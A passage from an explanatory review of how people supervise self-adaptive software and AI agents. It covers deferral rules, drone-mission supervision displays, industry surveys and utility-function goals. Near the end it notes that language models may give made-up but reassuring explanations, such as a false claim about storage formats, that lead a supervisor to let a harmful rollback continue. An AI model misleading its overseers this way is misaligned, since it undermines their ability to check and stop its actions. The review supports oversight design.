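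If nobody answered a question, the manager would treat the silence as permission to act on its own decision. The question invites the engineer into the loop, but an engineer who sleeps through the alert is on the loop, because the manager would act without a reply. The same system can therefore move between the two arrangements depending on whether someone replies.

Kaminski and colleagues had planned user studies to test these ideas but had not yet run them. Some later evidence supports their view that people value this kind of involvement. In the doctoral thesis *The Human in the Loop* (2014), Evers studied how 62 participants responded to notifications before and after a system adapted itself. The participants didn't prefer any particular design, but they clearly liked being able to understand and control what the system did. This is a reason to expect wider acceptance of such systems,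 but it doesn't show that the participants' control improved the results.

### Keeping people in just enough

By 2021 many self-adaptive systems used machine learning to find or choose their adaptations, so their designers no longer knew all the options in advance. In *If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?*, Elkhatib and Elhabbash (2021) argued that the main challenge had become keeping people in the loop "just enough" to guide how such systems develop. They accepted that automation was successfully pushing people out of the loop, but cited the automation paradox, that human intervention becomes more critical as automation increases.

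People make some of their contribution before the system runs. Experts in the field where the system will work know things that software engineers don't, and Elkhatib and Elhabbash complained that development teams rarely let these experts influence a system's internal design. Chen, Bahsoon and Yao (2020), in *Synergizing Domain Expertise with Self-Awareness in Software Systems*, had proposed a method for building engineers' expertise into the learning algorithms, which they described as keeping "engineers-in-the-loop". By the definitions used here, the engineers are still outside the loop, because only their knowledge is built into it.

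Elkhatib and Elhabbash also identified five tasks for which a running system still needs people:

- noticing early that a model has learned the wrong lesson, for example by fitting its training data too closely;
- recognising that the data are poor or the circumstances unusual, as when a factory's workers are on strike;
- weighing things that software can't readily measure, such as ethics and equality;
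- making certain grave decisions, such as pronouncing a patient dead;
- checking from time to time whether the system's goals are still the right ones.

The argument takes two pages and includes no experiment, and some parts are likely to remain valid longer than others. The case for giving people the first two tasks depends on their being better than software at spotting problems, which was a judgement about the systems of 2021. The case for the last task doesn't depend on that, because a company's goals come from people however good the software becomes. Pronouncing a patient dead may be similar, if a doctor is involved because society wants a person to make the decision.

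Elkhatib and Elhabbash left open the questions of when the system should ask for human input and how much it should ask for given a person's expertise and state of mind. "Just enough" gives a designer little guidance without answers to these questions.

### When a question is worth asking

One objection to putting people inside the loop is that it brings back the problems autonomic computing was supposed to remove. People take time to answer, get tired and behave unpredictably, and one person can hold up many machines. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* notes that several researchers saw the uncertainty people introduce as a risk in itself.

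The usual reply is that a system can include these weaknesses in its calculations and ask only when the answer is worth the trouble. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a general rule from research on "learning to defer", which studies when a model should pass a case to an expert. The system should hand over the decision when

expected loss if it decides > expected loss if the expert decides + cost of asking.

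Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's manager expects a rollback to cost $2,000 in lost orders on average. An engineer's decision would cut this to $200, but waking the engineer and waiting would cost $1,000. The manager should consult the engineer, because the total of $1,200 is less than $2,000. If the wait would cost $3,000 in lost sales, the manager should roll back without consulting the engineer.

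Early versions of this research assumed that experts perform equally well all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load is 50. Their software goes through a long series of images and either classifies each one or passes it to a simulated expert. The expert gets slightly better at first and then worse with every case, so after the early improvement, each request for help makes the next one less valuable.

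They scored each method by its accuracy across different divisions of work between software and expert. On four sets of images, their method beat the best older one by between 0.9 and 3 percentage points. On one of those sets, with each method trained for a particular pattern of fatigue, the lead was under 1 point when the expert stayed sharp and 5 points when the expert tired quickly. Their method also led when the fatigue curve came from real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. So accounting for fatigue helps most when people get very tired. However, no live expert took part, and sorting images is a much more clearly defined task than repairing servers.

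*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents working on separate tasks, each missing one piece of information. An agent can search the records for it, get on with other work, or ask a person whom all the agents share. That person is a bottleneck because they are available only some of the time and answer one question at a time.

One result is that the questions can't be ranked by looking at each task separately. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With these two tasks, the person should answer A first. Now add task C, which is less urgent still and whose answer isn't in the records. In the paper's example, the person should then answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records, leaving the person free to answer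 C.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay the other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules, one of which was to ask about everything. Its advantage over that rule grew with the number of tasks, reaching 59% with 48 tasks for one person. In a smaller test with real AI agents, when the person was always available and searching was expensive, the method did no better than asking every time.

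They also found that a good system may ask more often, because an agent with other work to do can gain by asking early and working while the person answers. Keeping people in "just enough" is therefore not the same as asking them as little as possible. But the tests replaced the person with a script that always gave the right answer, and the method needs a good estimate of how often the person is available. When the researchers set that estimate too low, the results were up to about 10% worse than the best possible.

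How a system asks for human help can matter as much as when it asks. In *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020) modelled explanations as helping an operator to act well but delaying the action, which is a serious drawback if a website is under attack. In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) did the same for advance warnings, which give operators time to understand a task before they have to do it, though operators may ignore them.

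All these models need information about people, and some of it is intrusive. Cámara and colleagues assumed that the system knows an operator's stress level. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that monitoring fatigue means collecting sensitive data such as heart rate. Employees might reasonably refuse this monitoring, or might learn that looking stressed gets them fewer calls at night. Cámara and colleagues acknowledged that people can have motives that conflict with policy, but their game put the operator and the software on the same side.

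The drawbacks of asking a person are also easier to model than the benefits. At the energy plant, the researchers specified the benefit in advance, as an extra 150 requests per second if the operator succeeded. A manager can learn from experience how long an engineer takes to answer and how often they are wrong at 2 a.m. It has much less evidence of the engineer's value when that value lies in knowing something that nobody put in the model. If the shop's manager has no record that a new release can change the storage format for orders, it will predict that the rollback will lose nothing, so under the rule it will not wake the engineer.

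## The case for supervising from outside the loop

At best, a human on the loop contributes knowledge missing from the system's model and causes almost no delay. The supervisor can step in without being asked. If the shop's engineer remembers the new storage format and sees on a screen that the manager is about to reinstall the old checkout, the engineer can stop the rollback even though nothing in the manager's model would trigger a request for help. On an ordinary night, the engineer doesn't slow the manager down, because it doesn't wait for approval.

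### From goals to participation to supervision

*Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* describes a historical shift in people's role from giving goals, to participating, to supervising. In this account, supervision is meant not only to relieve the bottleneck but also to make the system trustworthy and to prevent both misuse, which usually means relying on automation too heavily, and disuse, which means leaving useful automation switched off.

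One recommendation, meant for researchers rather than companies, is that test systems should support humans on the loop. Researchers use these systems to compare their methods. One example is a simulated news website that gets sudden surges of visitors. Support for humans on the loop is listed among the features a test system needs to be relevant to industry.

The evidence came from a survey led by Danny Weyns, a software engineering researcher at KU Leuven. *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) reported answers from 113 practitioners in 16 countries, 62 of whom worked with concrete self-adaptive systems. Twenty participants at the field's 2022 symposium then read a coded version of the answers. They split into three groups, drafted guidelines in two 90-minute sessions, and discussed the drafts together for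 an hour.

The answers support the recommendation less well than they seem to. The groups worked from practitioners' answers about difficulties, problems on which they wanted researchers' help, and opportunities that industry had not yet exploited. Among the opportunities, autonomous operation came up 10 times and human involvement 5 times. Four of those five answers were about personalisation and one was about human-machine interaction, so it isn't clear that any of them concerned supervision. On these figures, practitioners seem more interested in further automation than in giving people a new role.

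But a list of unexploited opportunities is unlikely to show demand for supervision, since a company that already supervises its systems would have no reason to mention it. A company can also want both more autonomous operation and someone to watch it. The figures don't contradict the recommendation, but they give it little support.

### What the full survey adds

The final version of the survey has better evidence because it includes a question about trust. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 184 of the 355 practitioners invited. The survey asked the 100 respondents who had worked with a self-adaptive system how they made sure they could trust the systems they built. Of the 91 who gave usable answers, 58 mentioned extensive testing, 27 mentioned monitoring and alerts while the system runs, and 22 mentioned human supervision. Only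 three mentioned verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification), although it is a major topic in academic research.

The question probably raised two of those numbers by offering testing and human supervision as example answers. The 27 mentions of monitoring and alerts came without such a prompt, and an alert is of little use unless somebody receives it. The survey therefore still supports the view that engineers rely on people to watch these systems.

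It is less clear that practitioners want to keep supervising. One respondent wrote "Human supervision until confident", and another described relaxing supervision gradually after a system goes live. For these engineers, supervision is a stage on the way to full automation. Weyns and colleagues recognised both attitudes, and expected the human role to remain important because many practitioners want someone who can act when something unexpected happens.

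Many companies in the survey were also far from having supervisors in the strict sense. Asked about most of their self-adaptive systems, 47 of the 100 respondents reported a mixture of semi-automated and fully automated ones, 31 reported semi-automation and 19 full automation. Two of the remaining three had no automation, and the third had systems that were "fully-automated till first incident". Some respondents described software that only raised alerts or made recommendations, leaving people to carry out the changes. In one case, apparently at a mine, an engineer had to approve the software's results before the plant's teams acted on them, which puts that engineer in the loop by the definitions used here.

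The gap between the two kinds of opportunity also widened in the full survey, where autonomous operation came up 37 times and human involvement 7 times. Weyns and colleagues nevertheless named the move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as a key opportunity for research with industry. The recommendation is therefore partly their own synthesis. Practitioners wanted more autonomy and worried about trust, and a human supervisor seems to address both. The researchers recruited respondents through their professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for industry as a whole. The survey also closed in July 2022, before companies began using AI agents to run their systems.

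One respondent pointed out that a series of automatic actions, each acceptable on its own, can cause an outage worse than the original fault. This may be the best reason for supervising a system instead of approving its actions. Someone approving the actions one at a time might well pass them all, while someone watching the whole system would at least have a chance of noticing that it was getting worse.

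### Two thousand actions a day

A hypothetical example illustrates the argument that people become a bottleneck. Suppose a large company's autonomic managers take 2,000 actions a day. If an engineer spends three minutes approving each one, the company needs 100 hours of work a day, or more than twelve people on eight-hour shifts. If the managers instead act alone and escalate only the most doubtful 1%, engineers review 20 cases a day. These cases are harder, so each takes ten minutes, for a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes.

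| What the engineers do | Calculation | Work per day |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 2,000 × 3 minutes | 100 hours |
| Review the 1% that the software escalates | 20 × 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Review the 1% and glance at the rest | 20 × 10 minutes + 1,980 × 10 seconds | 8 hours 50 minutes |

The company can be cautious and still save a lot of time. If the managers escalated 5% of their actions, the reviews would take less than 17 hours. They would have to escalate 30% before reviewing took as long as approving every action.

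However, the calculation assumes that the software escalates the right actions. Suppose 20 of the day's actions are harmful, and it escalates 15 of them but lets the other five go ahead. Supervision has saved 96 hours and 40 minutes, so it stops being worthwhile if the five take more than 19 hours and 20 minutes each to fix. A corrupted database could easily take that long. This comparison favors the approvers, though, because it assumes that people who decide on an action every three minutes would have caught all five.

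It also assumes that the escalations arrive evenly. A faulty release could produce all 20 in the same hour, creating 200 minutes of work. The company would need four engineers for that hour and would have little for them to review during the rest of the day.

The arrangement in the last row of the table has a more basic problem: nobody is on the loop, although a company would probably describe it that way. People are out of the loop for the 1,980 actions that nobody looks at, and they are in the loop for the 20 that the software escalates if it waits for an answer. To supervise the 1,980, the engineer needs a way to see trouble without inspecting each action, and a way to stop it.

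### A search for a drowning person

Jane Cleland-Huang and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame have designed these things in detail for DroneResponse, a system in which several small drones help emergency services. In a typical mission, the drones search a river for a drowning person. Each drone has a camera and image-recognition software, and runs its own MAPE-K loop to decide where to fly and how to respond to what it detects.

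*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a drone delivering a flotation device to distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the drone waits for a person to send it. With a human on the loop, the drone may start the delivery by itself, but the person can cancel it. In human-machine teaming, the person and the drone share what they know and decide together. Sharing information could matter if a rescue boat were about to reach the victim, because a device dropped then might get in the way.

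The researchers present teaming as a step beyond supervision. They build it from eight factors, such as whether people can see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. A supervisor also needs most of these. It is harder to say what deciding together means if the person and the machine disagree, or if the person doesn't reply. In the researchers' procedure for identifying a victim, the drone takes the decision back if nobody answers in time, so the person is on the loop by the test used earlier.

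### What a supervisor has to see

A supervisor needs to know what the system is doing and what it plans to do. DroneResponse shows each drone's position on a map, and a second screen shows the mission as a diagram of tasks, with a coloured token for each drone. The diagram might show two drones searching, one on standby and one that has found a victim. The display has to update continuously, because a still picture can be out of date within seconds. An equivalent screen for the online shop would show which servers run which version of the checkout, which servers the manager plans to change next, and how many payments are failing.

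Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, argue that the supervisor also needs to be told the reason for every decision. DroneResponse builds its explanations from a three-part template: what happened, what the drone did, and why. A drone might report that it has detected mist and flown eight metres lower because visibility is limited. The supervisor can then disagree with the reasoning as well as the action.

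An experiment suggests that more explanation is not always better for the supervisor. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) made five recordings, each about 90 seconds long, of simulated missions. They showed one recording to each of 78 crowd workers and all five to seven people with drone experience. They paused each recording after a drone had given an explanation, then asked the viewers what was happening.

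When two drones reacted to events at the same time, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events with minimal explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Each recording had about 16 viewers on average, so the difference is only a few people, but the comments are consistent with it. The most common complaint, with 22 mentions, was that things happened too fast. The screen showed four drones, while a company with 2,000 automatic actions a day has one every 43 seconds on average, day and night.

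Explanations can also lead people to believe things that aren't true. When a single drone correctly reported mist, the crowd workers answered 62.5% of the questions about the situation correctly. When a single drone wrongly identified an object on the ground as a person, they answered 23% correctly, and five of the seven experts also accepted the false report. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports. Their data can't quite establish that, because every recording contained some explanation and the viewers might have trusted the drone just as much without one.

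### Which alerts get through

DroneResponse limits the number of alerts on the screen. It always displays alerts that users have marked as essential. It ranks the others from 1 to 5 and displays them only while the total stays below a maximum. Both the users and the software can change these rules during a mission. For example, the software might send fewer alerts if the supervisor started responding more slowly.

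This is a sensible answer to overload, but it removes information just when the supervisor is busiest. The supervisor then depends heavily on a list of essential alerts that somebody has to draw up in advance. At the shop, a warning that a release has changed the storage format might look like a routine note for programmers, but during a rollback it would be the most important message on the screen.

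The researchers also used the software's confidence level to decide how much to explain. In an early trial, 83% of the students who tested the design couldn't follow or check all the events that happened at the same time. The revised version therefore showed a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision was below a threshold. But software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. In one recording, a drone reported mist that wasn't there, and the display left out the details because the drone's confidence was high. Two of the seven experts noticed the mistake.

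### Time to object, and a stop that lasts

Machines act faster than people can follow, so the supervisor may object to something that has already happened. DroneResponse deals with part of this by removing controls that no longer do anything. For example, if a drone has switched off its camera to save power on the way home, the button for its video disappears. This prevents useless commands but doesn't give the supervisor more time to object.

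Designers can sometimes give people time to object by having the system act on a forecast. The shop's servers ran out of memory at 2 a.m., but they had been losing it steadily since 12.30. By 1.30 the manager could have calculated that they had half an hour left. It could then have announced a rollback for 1.50, giving the engineer twenty minutes to object while customers could still pay. If the manager reacts only when the servers crash, the shop loses sales during any time allowed for a veto.

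The effect of a stop control also has to last after the person releases it. Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which software relied on a false reading and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. They also describe a less serious case involving a drone. Sunlight reflecting off a river disturbs the drone's sensors, and it begins an emergency landing in the water. A person orders it to climb, but when it resumes control of itself, the reflections trigger the landing again.

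They suggest detecting the cycle and restricting the drone's independence until a person restores it. The shop's manager could enter the same kind of cycle. If the engineer halts the rollback, the manager will still detect crashed servers the next time it monitors them, and will plan the same rollback again. The stop control therefore has to suspend the manager's permission to perform rollbacks as well as interrupt the one in progress.

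Agrawal and colleagues treat this authority as a set of permissions that people can change during a mission. A drone with a good record might be allowed to follow a possible victim without human confirmation. In weather that its image recognition was not trained on, the supervisor could withdraw that permission and require confirmation first. This would move the person from on the loop to in the loop for that kind of decision, without changing anything else the drone does.

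### Undoing and handing over

If an action is easy to undo, the supervisor doesn't need to catch it beforehand. Software has an advantage over drones here, since nobody can recall a flotation device after a drone has dropped it. Some of the engineers who answered Weyns and colleagues deliberately used this advantage. One sent traffic to a new system in steps of 10%, and another had automation that reversed its own steps if something went wrong. But reversing a change has consequences too. In the shop's case, the rollback is the dangerous step because the old version can't read the new orders. A supervisor needs to know what a reversal would lose before relying on it.

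The remaining component is escalation. A drone calculates two scores for each object that it classifies as a person. One is the probability that the classification is correct, and the other allows for noise in the image and for differences between the scene and the software's training images. If the scores are too low, the drone alerts a person to check the video and confirm or reject the sighting. If no one replies before the waiting period ends, the system records this and the drone decides for itself.

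Explicit requests seem to be the easiest for a supervisor to handle. In one of the recordings, a drone with a mechanical fault requested manual control, and the display showed a blinking icon. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. They did much better here than when they had to discover for themselves that a drone was wrong.

This design is one of the most complete accounts of what supervision requires, but there is less evidence of how well it works. In 2022 the researchers had built only some of the parts into the full system and called the framework a vision supported by examples. They had run their formal user studies in a simulator. A later version, *Human–machine Teaming with Small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (2024), illustrates the framework with both physical and simulated drones.

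A rescue mission also differs from a night shift at a data centre because its supervisor knows that it has begun, follows a handful of machines, and expects something to happen within minutes. The shop's engineer may go for weeks without needing to intervene. The mission's displays and controls could probably transfer to the data centre, but the supervisor's alertness is much less likely to.

### Language models between the supervisor and the system

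Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could make a self-managing system easier to instruct and question. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* reviews research on this and sets out a roadmap. The reviewers collected 5,874 papers and kept 219. Only three of the 5,874 came from conferences on self-adaptive systems, so most of the evidence is about robots, programming tools and other neighbouring subjects. The search ended in June 2024, and the models in those papers were much weaker than those of 2026.

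The roadmap lists three purposes for human-on-the-loop design. One is preference acquisition, or finding out what people want. In a project on shared work between people and robots, a language model converted remarks such as "I have back pain today" into a larger penalty for giving that person certain tasks. This could help with writing utility functions, which has long been difficult. If the shop's owner mentioned that a television advertisement would run at eight, the manager would give more weight to fast pages that evening. But goals often conflict, for example when faster pages cost more, and the reviewers found that research had not yet dealt properly with such conflicts.

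Transparency, the second purpose, means making the system's behaviour understandable. Language models can summarise code, describe why a controller acted, and turn thousands of log entries into a readable account. One study in the review tested a model on finding and explaining anomalies in logs. The model's average F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are real with the share of real anomalies it finds, was 0.412 out of 1. Yet six experts with over ten years' experience rated its explanations 4.42 out of 5 for usefulness and readability. A current model would very probably find more of the anomalies, but a supervisor still couldn't judge whether an explanation was correct by how clear it was.

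The roadmap's third purpose is collaboration, in which people and software divide the work and correct each other. In one project, a robot used a language model to decide when a person needed help and otherwise kept quiet. In another, users could inspect and change a model's intermediate steps before it continued.

Someone who corrects a step before the work can continue is in the loop, and someone whose preferences the system collects is mainly a source of goals. The roadmap therefore uses "on the loop" for all three roles that the guidelines had arranged as a historical sequence. This usage is loose, but it may describe real systems better than the sequence does, because the same engineer can set the shop's priorities in the morning, watch the manager in the afternoon, and answer its prompt about a rollback at night.

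The reviewers also warn that language models sometimes produce made-up facts. When a model helps to design a system, people can check its output before anyone depends on it, but a supervisor reading an explanation during an incident has little time to check. If the explanation includes a made-up but reassuring reason for the rollback, such as that both versions of the checkout use the same storage format, the engineer may let the rollback continue.

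## Whether expert judgement can be written down in advance

The shop's engineer is useful for knowing one fact, that the new release changed the storage format for orders. If a programmer had recorded that fact in a form the autonomic manager could use, together with a rule against losing orders, the manager would have rejected the rollback without the engineer. Likewise, if experts could state all their relevant knowledge and goals before a system started running, they could leave the loop and the system would perform no worse. Defenders of a human role reply that experts never write down some of what they know and want.

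### Rules, goals and scores

How much someone must know to write a policy depends on whether the policy is a rule, a goal or a utility function. *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, by Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, compares the three and calls a rule an action policy.

| Form | Example | What the author must know | What the software must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action policy | If pages take over 400 milliseconds for five minutes, add a server | Which action will help | Whether the condition holds |
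| Goal policy | Keep pages under 200 milliseconds | What counts as acceptable | Which actions will achieve it |
| Utility function | Count each 100 milliseconds as a loss of $2 an hour, add the cost of the servers, and keep the total as low as possible | What each outcome is worth | Which outcome is best, and how to reach it |

Walsh and colleagues object to action policies because the people who write them must know the low-level workings of the system, a burden that autonomic computing was supposed to remove. Specifying a goal removes that burden but gives the system no basis for improving further once it has met the goal, whereas a utility function provides one.

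Goals and utility functions shift the need for technical knowledge from the author to the software. The manager needs a model that predicts, for example, how fast pages will load if five servers share the current traffic. Developers may be unable to specify an accurate model of a complicated application in advance, so Walsh and colleagues' design allows for a component that learns one from measurements.

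They built a prototype data centre in which two applications shared three servers. Each application had its own utility function, based on a different measure of service. Each application's manager calculated the value of each possible number of servers, and a central arbiter divided the servers to give the highest total value. The software recalculated when demand changed or somebody edited a utility function. Owners can therefore put a value on things that matter to them, such as response time, instead of guessing what a server is worth.

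Software can learn how servers behave by observing them, but it can learn what the owner wants only from a person or from something people have written, such as a contract with a customer.

### The price of 100 milliseconds

Suppose the shop can run its checkout in two ways. Setup A responds in 400 milliseconds and costs $2 an hour. Setup B responds in 150 milliseconds and costs $5 an hour. The owner believes that slow pages lose sales, and writes this utility function:

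*U* = −*a* × (response time in units of 100 milliseconds) − cost

Here *a* is how many dollars an hour the shop loses for every 100 milliseconds its customers wait. The manager picks the setup with the higher score.

| Value of *a* | Score of setup A | Score of setup B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 − 2 = −6 | −1.5 − 5 = −6.5 | A |
| 1.2 | −4.8 − 2 = −6.8 | −1.8 − 5 = −6.8 | Either |
| 2 | −8 − 2 = −10 | −3 − 5 = −8 | B |

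Setup B costs $3 more and saves 250 milliseconds, so it is the better choice when 2.5*a* is more than 3, which means *a* is above 1.2. The decision therefore depends on whether 100 milliseconds costs the shop $1 or $2 an hour, which few shop owners could say offhand.

If the true value is 2 and the owner enters 1, the manager runs setup A and the shop is $2 an hour worse off. That comes to $48 a day, about what a careless administrator might waste by choosing the wrong setup for one service. But if the same formula governs 300 similar services, the loss is $14,400 a day. Kephart and Chess warned about this kind of magnification in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*.

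They added that such errors would be very hard to trace, because a policy affects the system only indirectly. In this example, nothing has failed, no alarm has gone off, and every manager has followed the formula correctly. The only symptom is slightly slow pages, and the cause is a single digit typed months ago. An attacker could also affect many machines by altering a policy instead of breaking into them one at a time.

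An error in the weight *a* does little harm when the true value is near the point where the choice flips, because the two setups are then almost equally good. When the manager makes the wrong choice, the loss is the difference between 2.5*a* and 3, using the true value of *a*. If the true value is 1.3, entering 1 costs the shop only 25 cents an hour.

Leaving something out of the formula can be far worse. The owner's formula doesn't include orders, so a setup that lost every order would score as well as one that kept them. The formula also gives the same value to every 100 milliseconds saved. With *a* at 2, a setup that costs $6 an hour and responds in 50 milliseconds scores −7, so the manager would choose it even if customers couldn't tell its speed from setup B's.

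### Two remedies for wrong goals

Kephart and Chess concluded that engineers had to help people specify their goals correctly and make systems behave reasonably when the goals were still wrong.

For the first job, they wanted simpler and clearer ways to express goals. They thought psychologists would have to help, because a system can overwhelm people with questions or give them too few options. Instead of asking the shop owner for *a*, the software could show the two setups with their prices. An owner who doesn't know what 100 milliseconds is worth may still find it easy to choose 150 milliseconds for $5, which would show that *a* is above 1.2.

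Researchers call the process of getting people to specify what they want preference elicitation. In his 2005 review of the field's problems, Kephart described utility functions as attractive in theory but difficult and awkward for people to specify. He thought they wouldn't be truly useful until engineers had developed suitable elicitation methods, perhaps by adapting ones from online commerce.

The software doesn't always need a precise answer. In *New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing*, Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues (2005) divided up computing resources using methods based on regret, which is the amount by which a choice could turn out worse than the best one. Suppose the owner is sure only that *a* lies between 1 and 2. Setup A could cost the shop up to $2 an hour, if *a* is 2. Setup B could cost it at most 50 cents an hour, if *a* is 1. The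 software can reasonably choose B without asking the owner anything more.

Patrascu and colleagues' methods found nearly optimal allocations from very little information about utility. This is encouraging, but the information came from computing elements, which can calculate an answer when queried. A person, such as a shop owner, may be unsure of the answer or may give a different one a week later.

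To make systems behave reasonably under wrong goals, Kephart and Chess wanted them to check goals before accepting them and guard against any that were inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible with the resources available. If somebody forgets the units and enters response times in single milliseconds, the formula, with *a* at 2, counts each millisecond as a loss of $2 an hour. The manager would then pay up to $500 an hour extra to save 250 milliseconds, an error that a simple spending limit would catch.

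No such check would catch an owner's mistake of entering 1 instead of 2, since both numbers are plausible. Kephart and Chess expected systems to fall back on "deep-seated notions" of acceptable behaviour when the checks failed. But somebody has to write those notions down too, or train them into the software, so part of the problem still has to be solved, only earlier.

### One hot sensor or ten

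The shop's formula has only two terms. *The Utility of Utility* (Kephart, 2011) describes an attempt to write a more realistic formula for cooling a data centre. Cooling can account for about half of a data centre's energy use, because operators tend to overdo it. The aim was simply to use as little energy as possible without letting any equipment get too hot. The obvious formula multiplies the value of the energy saved by a temperature factor, which is 1 if every sensor is below the limit and 0 if any sensor is above it.

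Kephart then compared having all ten sensors above the limit with having only one above it. The function scores both as zero, although most administrators would prefer one hot spot to ten. Once a single sensor has passed the limit, the function also does not reward the manager for keeping the other nine cool.

His solution was to replace the sudden drop with a gradual one. Each sensor gets the score

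1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*T*max − *T*)))

where *T* is the sensor's temperature, *T*max is the limit and α sets how steeply the score falls. With α at 2 and a limit of 80°F, a sensor at 75°F scores almost 1 and a sensor at 82°F scores about 0.02. The temperature factor is the product of all ten scores. It is about 0.02 if one sensor is at 82°F and the rest are at 75°F, and practically zero if all ten are at 82°F. The function now prefers the milder problem.

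However, somebody has to choose α, and few administrators would have an opinion about it. Kephart's team tried several forms of the function. One put a price on heat by estimating how much sooner the equipment would wear out, but the published estimates disagreed widely. The disk maker Seagate reported that a rise of 35°C cut a drive's lifetime to a quarter, while Google reported little deterioration below 40°C. Even an owner who cared only about money would have had to decide which estimate to believe.

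The team eventually produced functions that behaved sensibly, and the resulting fan settings saved 10 to 12% of the energy, which supports writing goals down. But Kephart found the flaw by looking at two cases and noticing that the answer was wrong. Experts can often recognise a bad result more easily than they can state in advance the rule it breaks. The rule here, that one hot sensor is better than ten, is so obvious that nobody would think to write it down.

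### Watching administrators work

IBM also sent researchers to study administrators at work. *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, by Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, describes visits to large American data centres to observe people who ran databases and websites. Two researchers made each visit, which lasted three to five days. They usually followed one administrator a day. One researcher took notes and occasionally asked questions while the other filmed. The visits produced nearly 200 hours of video.

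These administrators wrote a good deal down. One of them, Christine, had to move some database tables to a new file system, which she had never done before. Her colleague Mike had notes and scripts from the last time he did it. They rehearsed on test servers, editing the scripts by hand for each one. In the final rehearsal, a script failed because a semicolon had been lost during editing. Christine and Mike stopped the script but wrongly believed it had already created a faulty table. They spent a long time trying to delete this nonexistent table, and needed over an hour to return the system to its starting point.

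This is the sort of work that IBM wanted to automate, and software that filled in the server names would not have lost the semicolon. But Mike's notes spelled out only the routine part of the job. They also included instructions such as "Check that the tables were created properly", which are useful only to someone who already knows how to check and what to do if something is wrong.

The administrators didn't trust their own plans until they had tried them, and they could spend a week preparing a handful of commands. Barrett and colleagues thought rehearsal would become even more important in autonomic systems, because policies make a new kind of error possible. People using ordinary tools mistype commands or leave out steps, but an administrator can also enter a policy exactly as intended and have the software interpret it differently. The researchers recommended realistic test copies of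 live systems, quick ways to undo changes, and introducing new automation as recommendations first, much as the founders had proposed.

There was also no single person who had all the knowledge. *Distributed Cognition and Joint Activity in Computer-System Administration* describes a troubleshooting episode that lasted two and a half hours and involved eight people. One administrator told Barrett and colleagues that if running a system required understanding the whole of it, "we are lost". In another case, an administrator took a long time to trace a fault because a customer had changed a product at its own site without the administrator's knowledge. Interviewing that administrator in advance, however thoroughly, would not have revealed the change.

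### Rules that need a reader

In 2005, Kephart used the early results of this fieldwork to argue that writing policies would take more rounds of revision than many people had imagined. He gave the example of updating the operating system's patches every four months, a rule that looks easy to program. In practice, administrators might postpone a patch because they worried it would not work with their other software, or because the system was too busy to shut down.

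A programmer could add both exceptions, but would then have to define how busy is too busy and how serious a worry about compatibility has to be. The rule would also need an exception to those exceptions, for a patch that closes a hole attackers are already using. The rule can still be written, and it improves as exceptions are added. Each exception becomes easy to add after the case has come up once, but the first time, somebody has to notice that the rule is giving the wrong answer.

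Some policies are deliberately vague. *Policy-based IT Automation*, by Kandogan, Bailey and colleagues, draws on the IBM programme, which eventually covered 16 visits and more than 30 people in companies, universities and government. The paper describes Ryan, who allocated space in storage systems that many customers shared. His policy was to give each customer the reliability and efficiency they would have had if the whole system belonged to them. The policy did not specify how much performance that required, so Ryan had to judge it from his knowledge of the equipment and the other customers.

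A customer once asked for four terabytes for a server whose name in the request differed by one letter from the name in Ryan's automatically updated database. Ryan trusted the customer because the equipment's unique port number matched the request, and because he knew that the database sometimes recorded a network zone's name in place of a server's. Kandogan and colleagues concluded that policies often leave things out by design, because their authors expect a person to fill the gaps.

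That conclusion may reflect the policies' intended readers as much as the limits of writing. People wrote these policies for colleagues and had no reason to spell out what a colleague would know. An author writing for software would presumably include more. The observations also come from large organisations in the 2000s, so they are better evidence of how experts worked then than of what software can't do now.

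### What rules, data and language models can capture

"Expert judgement" covers at least three abilities: diagnosing known faults, judging new situations, and choosing between business aims. Each can be automated to a different extent.

| | Diagnosing known faults | Judging new situations | Choosing between business aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example at the shop | Recognising a memory leak from steadily rising memory use | Realising, the first time it happens, that a rollback would lose orders | Deciding whether lost orders are worse than a closed shop |
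| Written rules | Work well, but people must write and update many of them | Fail unless the author foresaw the situation | Record choices that people have already made |
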